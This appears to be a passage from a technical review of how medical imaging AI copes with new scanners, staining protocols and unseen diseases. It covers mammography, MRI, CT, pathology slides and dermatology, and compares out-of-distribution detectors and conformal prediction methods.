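The vendor then calculated a new threshold from some of the Grampian images. With that threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped at four of the mammography machines, on different dates. The image headers (data stored with each image about how it was made) showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade to the machines. Mia itself had not changed, but its monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade to between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The first human reader's specificity barely changed, from 95.1% to 95.6%. Mackenzie and colleagues describe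 the change in image sharpness as hardly visible to the human eye.

With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, and it would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The researchers were using past images, so nobody was wrongly recalled. They describe no OOD detector, and found the cause by plotting recall rates and reading image headers.

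Google's mammography system had a similar problem with the same Hologic model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 past cases from five English screening services. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Hologic machine.

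In November 2023, Kelly and colleagues began running the system live at 12 London sites, without affecting patients' care. They had set its threshold using images from about 2016. In the early weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After staff reviewed these rates and adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on past cases. Newer machines were probably only part of the cause of the high early rates, since Kelly and colleagues also point to changes in the human readers and in the mix of patients.

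In both of these cases the AI recalled too many women, but a new machine can also make it miss cancers, which is harder to notice because the workload falls. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested ProFound AI, a commercial program, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three kinds of machine. An executive at the vendor said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The median score was 3 out of 100 on mammograms from a Philips machine, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE.

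With a single threshold for all three machines, the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, 2 of 62 on the Siemens images and 2 of 20 on the GE images. Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 still left 8 cancers missed. Unlike in Grampian, a new threshold was not enough, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some programs should not be used on some machines. The numbers of cancers are small, and the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. They also simulated the program deciding alone, although the vendor intends it to assist a radiologist.

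A change of scanner manufacturer does not always cause harm. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of two human readers with an AI on 275,900 mammograms. For every manufacturer and site, the results were at least non-inferior to those of two human readers, meaning that any loss stayed within a margin set in advance. The remaining human reader may have hidden some of the AI's weaknesses. Even so, a detector that flagged every change of manufacturer would have raised many unnecessary alarms.

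### Harm in brain MRI

*The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) studied a model called AVRA. It rates brain shrinkage around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, on a scale doctors use when diagnosing dementia. One neuroradiologist rated 3,117 scans, and the researchers trained several versions of the model on different combinations of them.

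One set of AVRA's training scans came from a large American Alzheimer's project that had carefully matched its scanning protocols across sites. AVRA did well on scans from a European project that had used compatible protocols. It did substantially worse on routine scans from some clinics in a group of 12 European sites, where the contrast between tissues was visibly different.

Many patients at those sites had other kinds of dementia, so the disease could have been responsible instead of the scanner. To separate the two, Mårtensson and colleagues also examined the 193 scans there from people with Alzheimer's disease. The rating scale doesn't depend on the diagnosis, which makes the scanner a more likely explanation. Adding scans from a wider range of scanners and protocols to the training set improved the results on unfamiliar scans. The experiment didn't include an OOD detector. A radiologist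 could have seen this change in contrast but might not have known that it would affect the model.

Mårtensson and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Zech and colleagues in which a network could identify the hospital a chest X-ray came from. If pneumonia is common at one hospital in the training data, recognising that hospital's images can help a model predict the diagnosis, but this shortcut stops working at a new hospital.

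### Simple histograms against elaborate detectors

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors could pick out scans that differed from a model's training data. They trained one segmentation model to outline nodules in chest CT scans and another to outline a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MRI. For the scanner tests, they used 841 chest CT scans and 105 brain MRI scans from other datasets, which were made for the same tasks but with different scanners and protocols. Eleven other tests changed the patients or the body part, or added artificial faults.

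One study compared six existing detectors, with each threshold set so that 95% of familiar scans passed. A detector that guessed at random would then miss 95% of the unfamiliar scans. The four detectors not designed for segmentation missed between 59% and 84% on average. The two designed for three-dimensional segmentation missed 38% and 31%.

The researchers then built a much simpler detector that needs no neural network and very little computing power. It resamples each scan to a standard voxel size, rescales the brightness to a range from 0 to 1, and makes a histogram of the fraction of voxels in each brightness band. It then reduces the histogram to a shorter list of numbers and scores the scan by the Mahalanobis distance between that list and those of the training scans. This detector missed 25% of out-of-distribution scans on average, and in several tests it missed none.

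A new scanner or protocol often changes the brightness of the whole image. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, uses histograms for this reason. The method came second in the whole-scan part of the 2022 MOOD challenge. But a histogram doesn't record where anything is, so shuffling all the voxels in a chest scan would destroy the anatomy without changing the histogram.

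A detector can therefore do well on many of these tests without any information about anatomy. This is a problem for benchmarks that pair one public collection of scans with another, because the collections usually differ in several ways. In one of the MRI tests, for example, the unfamiliar scans came from people with healthy brains. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that these scans also came from other manufacturers' scanners and were taken without the contrast agent used for the training scans. A detector could score well by responding to the missing contrast agent, without being able to recognise a healthy brain.

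Vasiliuk and colleagues defend their benchmark as a test of general OOD detection and conclude that elaborate detectors overlook useful information about brightness. Both claims could be true. Anyone proposing a new detector for scans should at least show that it outperforms one based on brightness histograms.

The 25% figure is an average over all 13 tests, so the miss rate for new scanners may differ. A histogram might not have caught the Grampian upgrade, because sharpening mostly alters pixels near edges and may leave the overall distribution of brightness almost unchanged.

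### Should a detector flag a new scanner at all?

Some researchers want the diagnostic model to cope with ordinary scanner differences and the detector to ignore them. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025), Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan say that existing detectors are often too sensitive and flag any departure from the training data. They pretrained a network without labels on 10,432 varied CT scans, then trained it to outline lung tumours using 317 scans, all made on Siemens scanners with contrast dye and a smooth kernel.

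The network was also tested on 140 scans from another collection, which included scans from GE scanners, scans without contrast dye and scans with sharper kernels. Accuracy fell only slightly in most versions of the network. It fell further for some combinations of kernel and missing dye in two versions, one of which was pretrained on different data. Varied pretraining can therefore make some scanner changes fairly harmless, and flagging those changes would waste radiologists' time.

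RF-Deep takes features from four cubes around each suspected tumour and passes them to a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose results are averaged, which is trained with examples of outliers. Its AUROC was 0.96 for detecting chest scans of patients with blood clots in the lungs and 1.00 for detecting scans of kidney cancer. These are different diseases and body parts, and scans from other scanners counted as familiar, so the results are not evidence that RF-Deep can detect a new scanner.

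Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also discuss a 2022 method by González and colleagues, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to find silent failures in models that outline COVID-19 lung damage. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan applied a Mahalanobis detector to their own network, the detector's AUROC was 0.99 for kidney cancer scans but 0.87 for scans with blood clots in the lungs. These results again concern differences in disease, so they don't show how well the distance would detect a harmful change of scanner.

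Strict filtering can also leave a hospital to read most of its scans without a model's help. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2023) describes a set of models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from routine hospital scans made over many years, and that return no diagnosis when their uncertainty is too high. The diagnoses they returned were correct 90.2% of the time, but covered only 5,564 of 18,914 scans (29%).

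### Detectable changes and harmful changes

The breast-screening evaluations and Mårtensson and colleagues measured how a change affected accuracy, but didn't test whether a detector noticed it. In their main results, Vasiliuk and colleagues compared detectors, not the accuracy of the tumour outlines. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, measured both accuracy and detection on the same scans.

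They used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, made between 2005 and 2017 to plan radiotherapy. Models predicted four outcomes from the scans: death from any cause, and the cancer returning at its original site, nearby or in distant parts of the body. For each of four scanner settings, the researchers trained on scans with the more common values. They then tested on 100 scans with those values and 100 with the less common ones:

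| Setting | Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.976–1.172 mm | 0.805–0.969 mm |
| Exposure time | 1,000 ms | 1,831–2,289 ms |
| Slice thickness | 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| X-ray tube current | 300 mA | 305–490 mA |

These changes are modest. All else being equal, increasing slice thickness from 2 mm to 2.5 mm would reduce relative noise by only about 11%.

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the concordance index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient whose cancer returned or who died sooner. As with AUROC, 0.5 is what chance would give. The index fell in all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, but the size of the drop varied widely. For death from any cause, the change in slice thickness lowered it from 0.658 to 0.657. For distant spread, the change in exposure time lowered it from 0.89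 to 0.59.

The large drops are uncertain because they depend on few patients. Only 293 of the 2,366 patients had distant spread, so a test set of 100 would contain about 12 such patients on average, and about six with nearby recurrence. Treatments and patients may also have changed along with scanner settings over the 12 years, so the settings may not explain the whole loss.

The detectors did poorly. For the models predicting death, the average AUROC was 0.41 for the energy score and 0.50, which is chance level, for the maximum softmax probability. Zhao and colleagues explain that these scores are designed for classifiers, whose outputs are larger when they are more confident. A survival model's outputs describe risk over a series of time periods, and a larger output doesn't mean more confidence.

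One proposed alternative, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk in each period exceeds the training average. It did best on average for every outcome, but its average AUROCs were only 0.56 to 0.59. It also has a weakness for clinical use, because a familiar scan of a very sick patient would get a high score simply because the predicted risk is high.

Zhao and colleagues' main comparison omits the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods. This gap is important because the leading feature method in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests responded strongly to equipment. Better detectors might therefore find these scanner changes more easily, but they would not show which changes matter.

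In this benchmark, how well HazardDev detected a change was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the two was 0.26, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.05. For nearby recurrence, the change in pixel spacing lowered the concordance index by only 0.03, and HazardDev detected it with an AUROC of 0.61. The change in slice thickness lowered the index by 0.16, but HazardDev's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

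A rule that reads the image headers would be a much simpler way to detect these particular changes. Zhao and colleagues sorted the scans by values stored in the headers, so a rule using the same values would have separated the two groups perfectly. A hospital could use such a rule to send a scan for extra checking whenever a setting fell outside the range the developer had tested the model on.

Image processing is harder to check this way. Mackenzie and colleagues found that each mammography manufacturer stores its processing settings in a different part of the header, often as letters and numbers with no key. Headers can also be incomplete or wrong. But the headers in Grampian did record the new software version, so a rule that flagged unfamiliar versions could have raised an alarm at the first image after each upgrade. Another upgrade might not have affected Mia, so staff would still have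 had to test it on the new images to learn that this upgrade roughly tripled its recall rate.

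## Do detectors notice new slide scanners, stains and tissues in pathology?

A pathology image depends on how the laboratory prepares the slide as well as on the scanner. A technician preserves a piece of tissue in formalin, sets it in wax, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide under magnification to make a whole-slide image.

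Laboratories prepare and scan slides slightly differently. Trillium's *Developing Robust AI Applications for Clinical Use* lists fixation, slice thickness and the staining protocol as sources of variation, along with the scanner's light source, sensor and optics. A model's accuracy can drop even when the same glass slides go through a different scanner.

### From one slide to thousands of tiles

A slide image 40,000 pixels on each side has 1.6 billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into tiles. This image would give up to about 6,100 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.

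*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way of combining tile predictions. Its network distinguishes two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The network computes a probability for each tile, and the software averages these over the slide and then over all of a patient's slides. Each training slide had one diagnosis, and all its tiles inherited that label, even those showing only normal tissue.

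Newer systems often start from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many kinds of slide. It turns each tile into a list of features, and a small second network learns how much weight to give each tile. Some foundation models also produce a single list of features for the whole slide.

An OOD detector can score tiles or whole slides. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that one slide can contain both familiar and unfamiliar tissue. Suppose familiar tiles score 0.1, unfamiliar ones score 0.9, and 60 of a slide's 6,000 tiles contain a rare tumour. The slide's average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of an ordinary slide. Flagging a slide because of a single tile doesn't work either, because if the threshold passes 95% of familiar tiles, an ordinary slide of this size will have about 300 tiles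 above it.

An average across tiles should detect a new scanner or stain, because the change affects every tile, but a small patch of unfamiliar tumour is easier to find tile by tile.

### Accuracy on an unseen scanner

In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy fell on slides from new scanners, using lymph node slides from five medical centres. They trained networks to tell tumour tiles from normal ones on slides from three centres that used the same scanner. A simple network correctly classified 88.0% of tiles from that scanner, 78.4% from a second scanner and 51.2% from a third. A larger network correctly classified 87.2%, 74.3% and 60.0%, respectively.

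The filters in the larger network responded to only one or two colours, which probably explains much of the drop. When Stacke and colleagues randomly altered the colours during training, often to unnatural ones, the simple network's accuracy on the two unseen scanners rose to 82.3% and 80.2%. Each unseen scanner was used at only one centre, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the centre's staining.

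Stacke and colleagues also proposed a measure called representation shift, which compares how a network responds to two sets of images. For each filter in the last convolutional layer, it takes the average response to every tile, and then compares the distribution of these averages in the training set with the distribution in the new set:

R = (1/L) · Σ W(training responses of filter i, new responses of filter i)

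L is the number of filters, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one filter's responses go from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4, its distance is 1. If a second filter's responses don't change, its distance is 0, and R, the average of the two distances, is 0.5.

Accuracy tended to be lower where R was higher, although the relationship was loose. Training with altered colours improved accuracy and greatly reduced R. This is useful because R should be smaller for a scanner change that the network can handle than for one it can't. A detector that compared only the images would give the same warning whether or not the network had been trained with altered colours.

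The measure needs no diagnoses for the new slides, so a laboratory could scan a batch on a new scanner and compute R before using the model on patients. R can't identify which individual slides to distrust, and Stacke and colleagues call it coarse.

Later work on whole datasets reached similar conclusions. *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) used a generative model of the training images to measure changes of stain or scanner. This measure correlated strongly with a segmentation model's performance on the changed images. The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) recommends comparing the features inside a network rather than raw pixel values.

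Batch measures can also detect changes that no single slide shows. *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives the example of a model validated on slides from several hospitals but used mostly at a few of them. Each slide resembles the validation slides, so a detector that checks them one at a time will usually miss the change, even if the model is less accurate at those hospitals.

### Uncertainty on single tiles

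A change of hospital doesn't always reduce accuracy. Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, trained networks to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using slides from six hospitals. A plain network was 90.5% accurate on test slides from the training hospitals and 94.3% accurate on slides from another hospital. It may have helped that the training slides were more varied than those of Stacke and colleagues, which came from a single scanner.

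The same network was less accurate on lymph nodes containing colon cancer, at 79.0%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose to 11.8 percentage points from 2.1 at the outside hospital. If the whole gap was overconfidence, the network was about 91% confident on average. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap to 7.5 points but was no more accurate. So the uncertainty scores did not rise enough to match the loss of accuracy.

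Thagaard and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty could pick out squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck, a cancer missing from the training slides. The AUROC was 0.60 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.64 for the plain network, 0.73 for the ensemble and 0.86 for mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Even with mixup, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar tumour would also have flagged 47.5% of the familiar samples. The missed warnings might have done limited harm here, because the networks still separated tumour from normal tissue with 87.5% to 89.7% accuracy.

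In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) got better results with lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells. Their networks had also learned to tell normal lymph nodes from breast cancer. They gave one network several output layers, or heads, and used these to estimate its uncertainty in a single run. The best version had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.883 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.868 for an ensemble.

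In 2023 Linmans and three co-authors moved from tiles to whole slides. According to Kahya and colleagues, this method applies a threshold to the entropy of the tile outputs, and the right threshold varies by task. So developers would have to choose it again for each use.

### TRUECAM

TRUECAM, the system that Zhang and colleagues built around their lung cancer classifier, combines a detector with a limit on the error rate. It changes the network in two ways so that distances between features are more meaningful. An ordinary network can give very different images nearly the same features, and then no distance score can separate them. TRUECAM limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, with the aim of keeping the features h(x) within these bounds for any two images:

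L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

L₁ and L₂ are positive constants, so images that are far apart should stay apart.

The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures the similarity of two tiles as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 but only 0.01 at a distance of 3. The training tiles therefore provide little information about a tile far from all of them, and the model's uncertainty about that tile stays high.

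TRUECAM also discards tiles that don't help with the diagnosis. It sorts the training tiles into three clusters and removes the one in which the two cancers are most mixed. That cluster held two-thirds of the tiles. A pathologist examined some ambiguous tiles and found inflamed normal lung, connective tissue and dead tissue.

Zhang and colleagues compared two scores for whole cases. The probability-based score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, averaged over N tiles:

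s(x) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ max pₖ(tile i)

The uncertainty-based score uses the Gaussian process instead, and represents each patient by the tiles with the lowest uncertainty. The OOD set was 218 slides of normal lung tissue taken from beside tumours. The probability-based score had an AUROC of 0.960, and the uncertainty-based score 0.910. The ranking reversed when Zhang and colleagues built TRUECAM on foundation models. The uncertainty-based score reached 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH, compared with 0.967 and 0.854 for the probability-based score. A developer would have to test both scores for each model.

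In a preprint of the same work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had used a different OOD set of 698 slides from 631 patients with cancers outside the lung. The best AUROC was 0.949, but catching 99% of these slides meant also flagging 39% of the familiar cases. Cancers from other organs were thus no easier to detect than normal lung, probably because they are still cancers and some share features with the two lung cancer types.

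### What the error guarantee assumes

TRUECAM's limit on errors comes from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of always choosing one. The developer runs the model on calibration patients whose diagnoses are known and gives each patient a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. With 100 patients and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 96th smallest score. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

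Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the set contains only the first, but at 0.6 and 0.4 it contains both, which in effect leaves the case to a pathologist. In a test on 89 patients, this reduced wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than 4 and left about 15 cases undecided.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct diagnosis for at least 95% of patients on average, but only if the new patients and the calibration patients are exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same distribution. A slide of normal lung breaks this assumption because neither of the two possible diagnoses is correct.

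Zhang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and OOD cases and measured how often the prediction set contained the correct answer. Without a detector, it did so in 47.7% of cases, about what one would expect if it did so for 95% of the familiar cases and none of the OOD cases.

With the detector set to catch 98% of OOD cases, the figure rose to 93.1%, but the detector also flagged 13.1% of the familiar cases. Starting from 1,000 cases of each kind, it would leave 869 familiar and 20 OOD cases unflagged. If the guarantee held for the 869 familiar cases, the overall figure would be about 93%, so the 20 missed OOD cases are enough to explain the shortfall.

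To make up for missed cases, TRUECAM adds conformal risk control, which widens the prediction sets until the error rate on calibration data meets the target. Coverage then stayed near 95% as the share of OOD cases varied, but more patients had both diagnoses in their prediction set. The adjustment needs calibration data that include OOD cases, so it may not work for unanticipated kinds of slides.

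The guarantee can also fail at a new laboratory, even if all its patients have one of the two cancers. When Zhang and colleagues moved the model to a second collection of slides, they recalculated the threshold using 100 patients from that collection. A hospital that wanted the same guarantee would need a similar set of local patients with known diagnoses.

### A detector that needs no training

In August 2026, Kahya and colleagues introduced ZIO, which needs only the names of the familiar diagnoses and one example slide of each. It uses foundation models that are trained on images paired with text and give a picture and its description similar features.

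For each diagnosis c, ZIO averages the text features of phrases that use its various names. It then takes the image features of the example slide, averages the two lists with equal weight and rescales the result to length 1. This gives a reference point w_c. If z is the list of features for a new slide, also of length 1, the score is:

s(x) = −(the largest value of zᵀw_c over all diagnoses)

The product zᵀw_c is the cosine similarity between z and w_c, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. A slide scores high if it has low similarity to every familiar diagnosis.

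A second version builds each reference point from the ten tiles of the example slide that best match the text, and compares a new slide using its ten best-matching tiles for each diagnosis. This prevents fat and normal tissue from diluting the comparison. But a slide with ten convincing tiles of lung cancer could pass even if it also contains something unfamiliar.

Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five public collections, repeating each test with 30 random choices of example slides. The table gives some of the average results. The last column is the share of OOD slides that the whole-slide version would accept at a threshold that passes 95% of familiar slides:

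| Familiar slides | OOD slides | AUROC, whole slide | AUROC, tiles | OOD slides accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lung cancers | A different staining method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| Two lung cancers | Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Two lung cancers | Colon cancer | 0.97 | 0.92 | 22% |
| Two lung cancers | Breast cancer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Two lung cancers | Uterine cancer | 0.94 | 0.95 | 38% |
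| Two lung cancers | Benign lung conditions that resemble cancer | 0.97 | Not given | Not given |
| Two lung cancers | Rare lung cancers | 0.87 | Not given | Not given |
| Seven rare brain tumours | 118 other brain tumours | 0.93 | 0.75 | 28% |

Combining text and image features guards against some bad failures. In one test, the familiar slides used immunohistochemistry, which stains particular proteins, and the OOD slides were H&E slides of brain tumours. Text alone had an AUROC of 0.15, meaning it usually rated the OOD slides as more familiar than the immunohistochemistry slides. Image features alone and the combination both scored above 0.99.

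ZIO also beat 40 existing detectors that used the same foundation model features. On rare lung cancers, the Mahalanobis method came second with 0.80. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the existing detectors, because Kahya and colleagues ran them on a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, after reshaping each list of features into an image one pixel high. They acknowledge that simpler classifiers are more common for such features, but they chose ResNet-18 because most of the detectors were designed for similar networks.

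### How hard are these tests?

Slides from another organ are a useful test of a detector, but laboratories normally record where a specimen came from. A rule that checks this record could stop most uterine slides from reaching a lung model, whereas ZIO would accept 38% of uterine slides at the usual threshold. Records are less helpful for lymph nodes, where the tumour may have spread from an unknown site.

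Rare cancers of the same organ are harder to flag as OOD, and even the AUROC of 0.87 may be too high. The familiar lung cancers came from one collection and the rare ones from another, so the detector could have responded partly to differences in staining or scanning. The benign lung slides also came from a separate collection. TRUECAM's test on normal lung is less exposed to this problem because its familiar and OOD slides came from the same project. Gutbrod and colleagues' results on tumour slides suggest that the effect can be large, since their leading detector did far worse when the scanner and staining stayed the same.

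Neither system has been tested with only the scanner changed. ZIO detected a different staining method almost perfectly, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to slight colour differences between two laboratories' H&E slides. Its AUROC for breast cancer was about 0.95 in each of three collections. This suggests that it can recognise unfamiliar tissue from several sources, but doesn't show whether ordinary lung cancer slides from a new laboratory would cause false alarms. Kahya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pocevičiūtė and others, which found that existing pathology detectors worked poorly on slides from outside institutions.

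Zhang and colleagues came closer to answering this question when they applied TRUECAM to the second collection. Removing the cases with the highest OOD scores improved accuracy on the rest, and a stricter threshold improved it further. But they don't know what caused the original loss of accuracy. The score they used for this network is also based on the classifier's confidence, so removing high-scoring cases would probably have improved accuracy even if the laboratory hadn't changed.

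A more direct test would scan the same glass slides on two machines, then compare both the diagnoses and the detector's scores. The tissue and staining would be identical, so any difference would come from the scanning.

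## Do detectors recognise diseases the model was never taught?

A skin classifier trained on eight diagnoses has eight outputs, and the softmax makes their probabilities add up to 1. At least one diagnosis must therefore get 12.5% or more, whatever the photograph shows. If psoriasis is not among the eight, the model still assigns one of them to a patient with psoriasis. A chest X-ray model with a separate output for each disease can score all of them low, but that result is read as a healthy chest rather than an unknown disease.

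A condition the model was never taught is usually near-OOD. A photograph of psoriasis can come from the same clinic and camera as the training images, and most of it may show ordinary skin. Only the diseased patch is new, and it may look like a disease the model was taught. Training can make this worse because it favours features that separate the training diagnoses. If pinkness is enough to distinguish one skin cancer from the other seven diagnoses, training does little to teach the network how that cancer differs from a pink scar. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) places visually similar medical conditions in a "fine-grained" category beyond near-OOD.

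Cao and colleagues compared how well detectors recognise unseen diseases and other kinds of OOD image. They trained classifiers on ten chest findings and held out four: enlarged heart, nodule, mass and collapsed lung. Many detectors were good at detecting unrelated images and chest films taken from the wrong angle. No method was consistently better than guessing on the held-out findings, even though the researchers had used one of the four to set up each detector before testing it on the other three.

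### The hidden class in the 2019 skin cancer challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin images and runs contests for software that makes diagnoses from them. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 contest. The organisers gave entrants 25,331 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that removes glare from the skin. The images covered eight diagnoses: moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesions.

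The 8,238 test images included a ninth class, "not trained", for which entrants had no examples. It contained scars, infections, benign growths, normal variations in skin colour, and inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 of these images, a quarter of the test set. Entrants knew that the class existed and had to give each image a score for it.

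On average, the 25 best algorithms correctly labelled 11% of the "not trained" images, the same share as random guessing among nine classes would achieve. The "not trained" label was also weak evidence that a disease was new to the algorithm, since the same algorithms gave it to 8% of squamous cell carcinomas and 7% of actinic keratoses.

Most of the hidden images showed benign conditions, but the algorithms labelled 47% of them as cancer: 32% as basal cell carcinoma, 8% as melanoma and 7% as squamous cell carcinoma. They labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink, and 31% of normal skin variants as melanoma. A clinic that relied on the software alone would have done many needless biopsies.

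Some entrants had tried to handle the hidden class by using the entropy of the outputs as a sign of uncertainty, and others by allowing an image to belong to none of the eight classes. The winning team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes and trained a model on them, but its algorithm recognised 1.6% of the images in the hidden class.

The scoring may partly explain this. ISIC ranked entrants by balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the nine classes, so the hidden class counted for only a ninth of the score. Recognising another 10% of its images would have added 1.1 points, and a team could lose that much by wrongly rejecting a few lesions of familiar types. The contest may therefore understate what detectors could do at the time.

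Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to sort 1,269 of the test images into the same nine classes. The dermatologists labelled 26% of the hidden images correctly, compared with 6% for all the algorithms and 1% for the top three. They also had a higher AUROC, so badly placed thresholds can't explain the gap. On listed diseases, the top three algorithms usually did better than the dermatologists, with 91% against 70% for basal cell carcinoma and 76% against 56% for moles. The dermatologists' 26% is also low, but they had only a still image, whereas in a clinic they could have asked about an old injury or looked at the rest of the skin.

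Some later work leaves the hidden class out of testing. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* tested its classifier on the other 6,191 images because the classifier covers only eight diagnoses. This is a reasonable way to compare classifiers on those diagnoses, but it removes every image for which all eight would have been wrong.

### Using some rare diseases to catch others

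A developer may have a few images of each of many rare diseases, too few to teach the model to diagnose each one but perhaps enough to teach it to recognise when a case is none of the diseases it can diagnose. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested this idea at Google in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, using 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The 26 most common conditions had at least 100 cases each and made up about 80% of the cases. Another 199 conditions made up the rest, and some had only one case.

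The researchers used 68 of the rare conditions for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, with no condition in more than one group, so a detector could not succeed just by memorising the rare diseases it had trained on. The common and rare cases came from the same collection, so a detector was also unlikely to distinguish them by differences between cameras.

The simplest design adds one output, called a reject bucket, for all the rare conditions. These may have little in common with one another, which makes the bucket hard to learn. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 training conditions its own output, for a total of 94. Their hierarchical outlier loss works as follows:

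1. The network computes 94 probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The fine loss is −log p(c), where c is the correct condition.
3. The 68 rare-condition probabilities add up to p(out), and the 26 common ones to p(in). The coarse loss is −log p(out) for a rare case and −log p(in) for a common one.
4. Training minimises the fine loss plus λ times the coarse loss, with λ = 0.1.
5. For a new patient, the unfamiliarity score is s(x) = p(out).

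Suppose a training image shows a rare condition. The network assigns a probability of 0.2 to that condition, 0.5 to the other rare conditions combined and 0.3 to the common ones. The fine loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61, the coarse loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and the total is 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.36 ≈ 1.65. The coarse loss falls whenever probability moves from a common condition to any rare one, even the wrong one. This is useful for an unseen disease, which has no output of its own, because the score is the sum of the rare outputs. If each of the 68 rare outputs gets 1%, the score is 0.68.

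The table compares this with other methods, all starting from the same pretrained network except the last row, which averages five networks with two kinds of pretraining:

| Method | AUROC | Familiar cases flagged when catching 95% of unseen conditions | Accuracy on the 26 common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.68 | 90% | 69% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.72 | 81% | 69% |
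| Outlier exposure | 0.73 | 81% | 68% |
| Reject bucket | 0.76 | 72% | 73% |
| 68 separate outputs, no coarse loss | 0.78 | 73% | 76% |
| Hierarchical outlier loss | 0.79 | 66% | 74% |
| Five networks with hierarchical loss | 0.83 | 61% | 76% |

Training on examples of rare conditions improved detection, and including more conditions improved it further. The AUROC was 0.73 with 17 rare conditions, 0.77 with 34 and 0.79 with all 68. The coarse loss needs a small weight, however, because raising λ to 1 cut the AUROC to 0.71 and accuracy on the common conditions to 50.5%. With three other kinds of pretraining, the hierarchical loss still beat the reject bucket at detection, but it lowered accuracy on the common conditions by 2 to 5 points.

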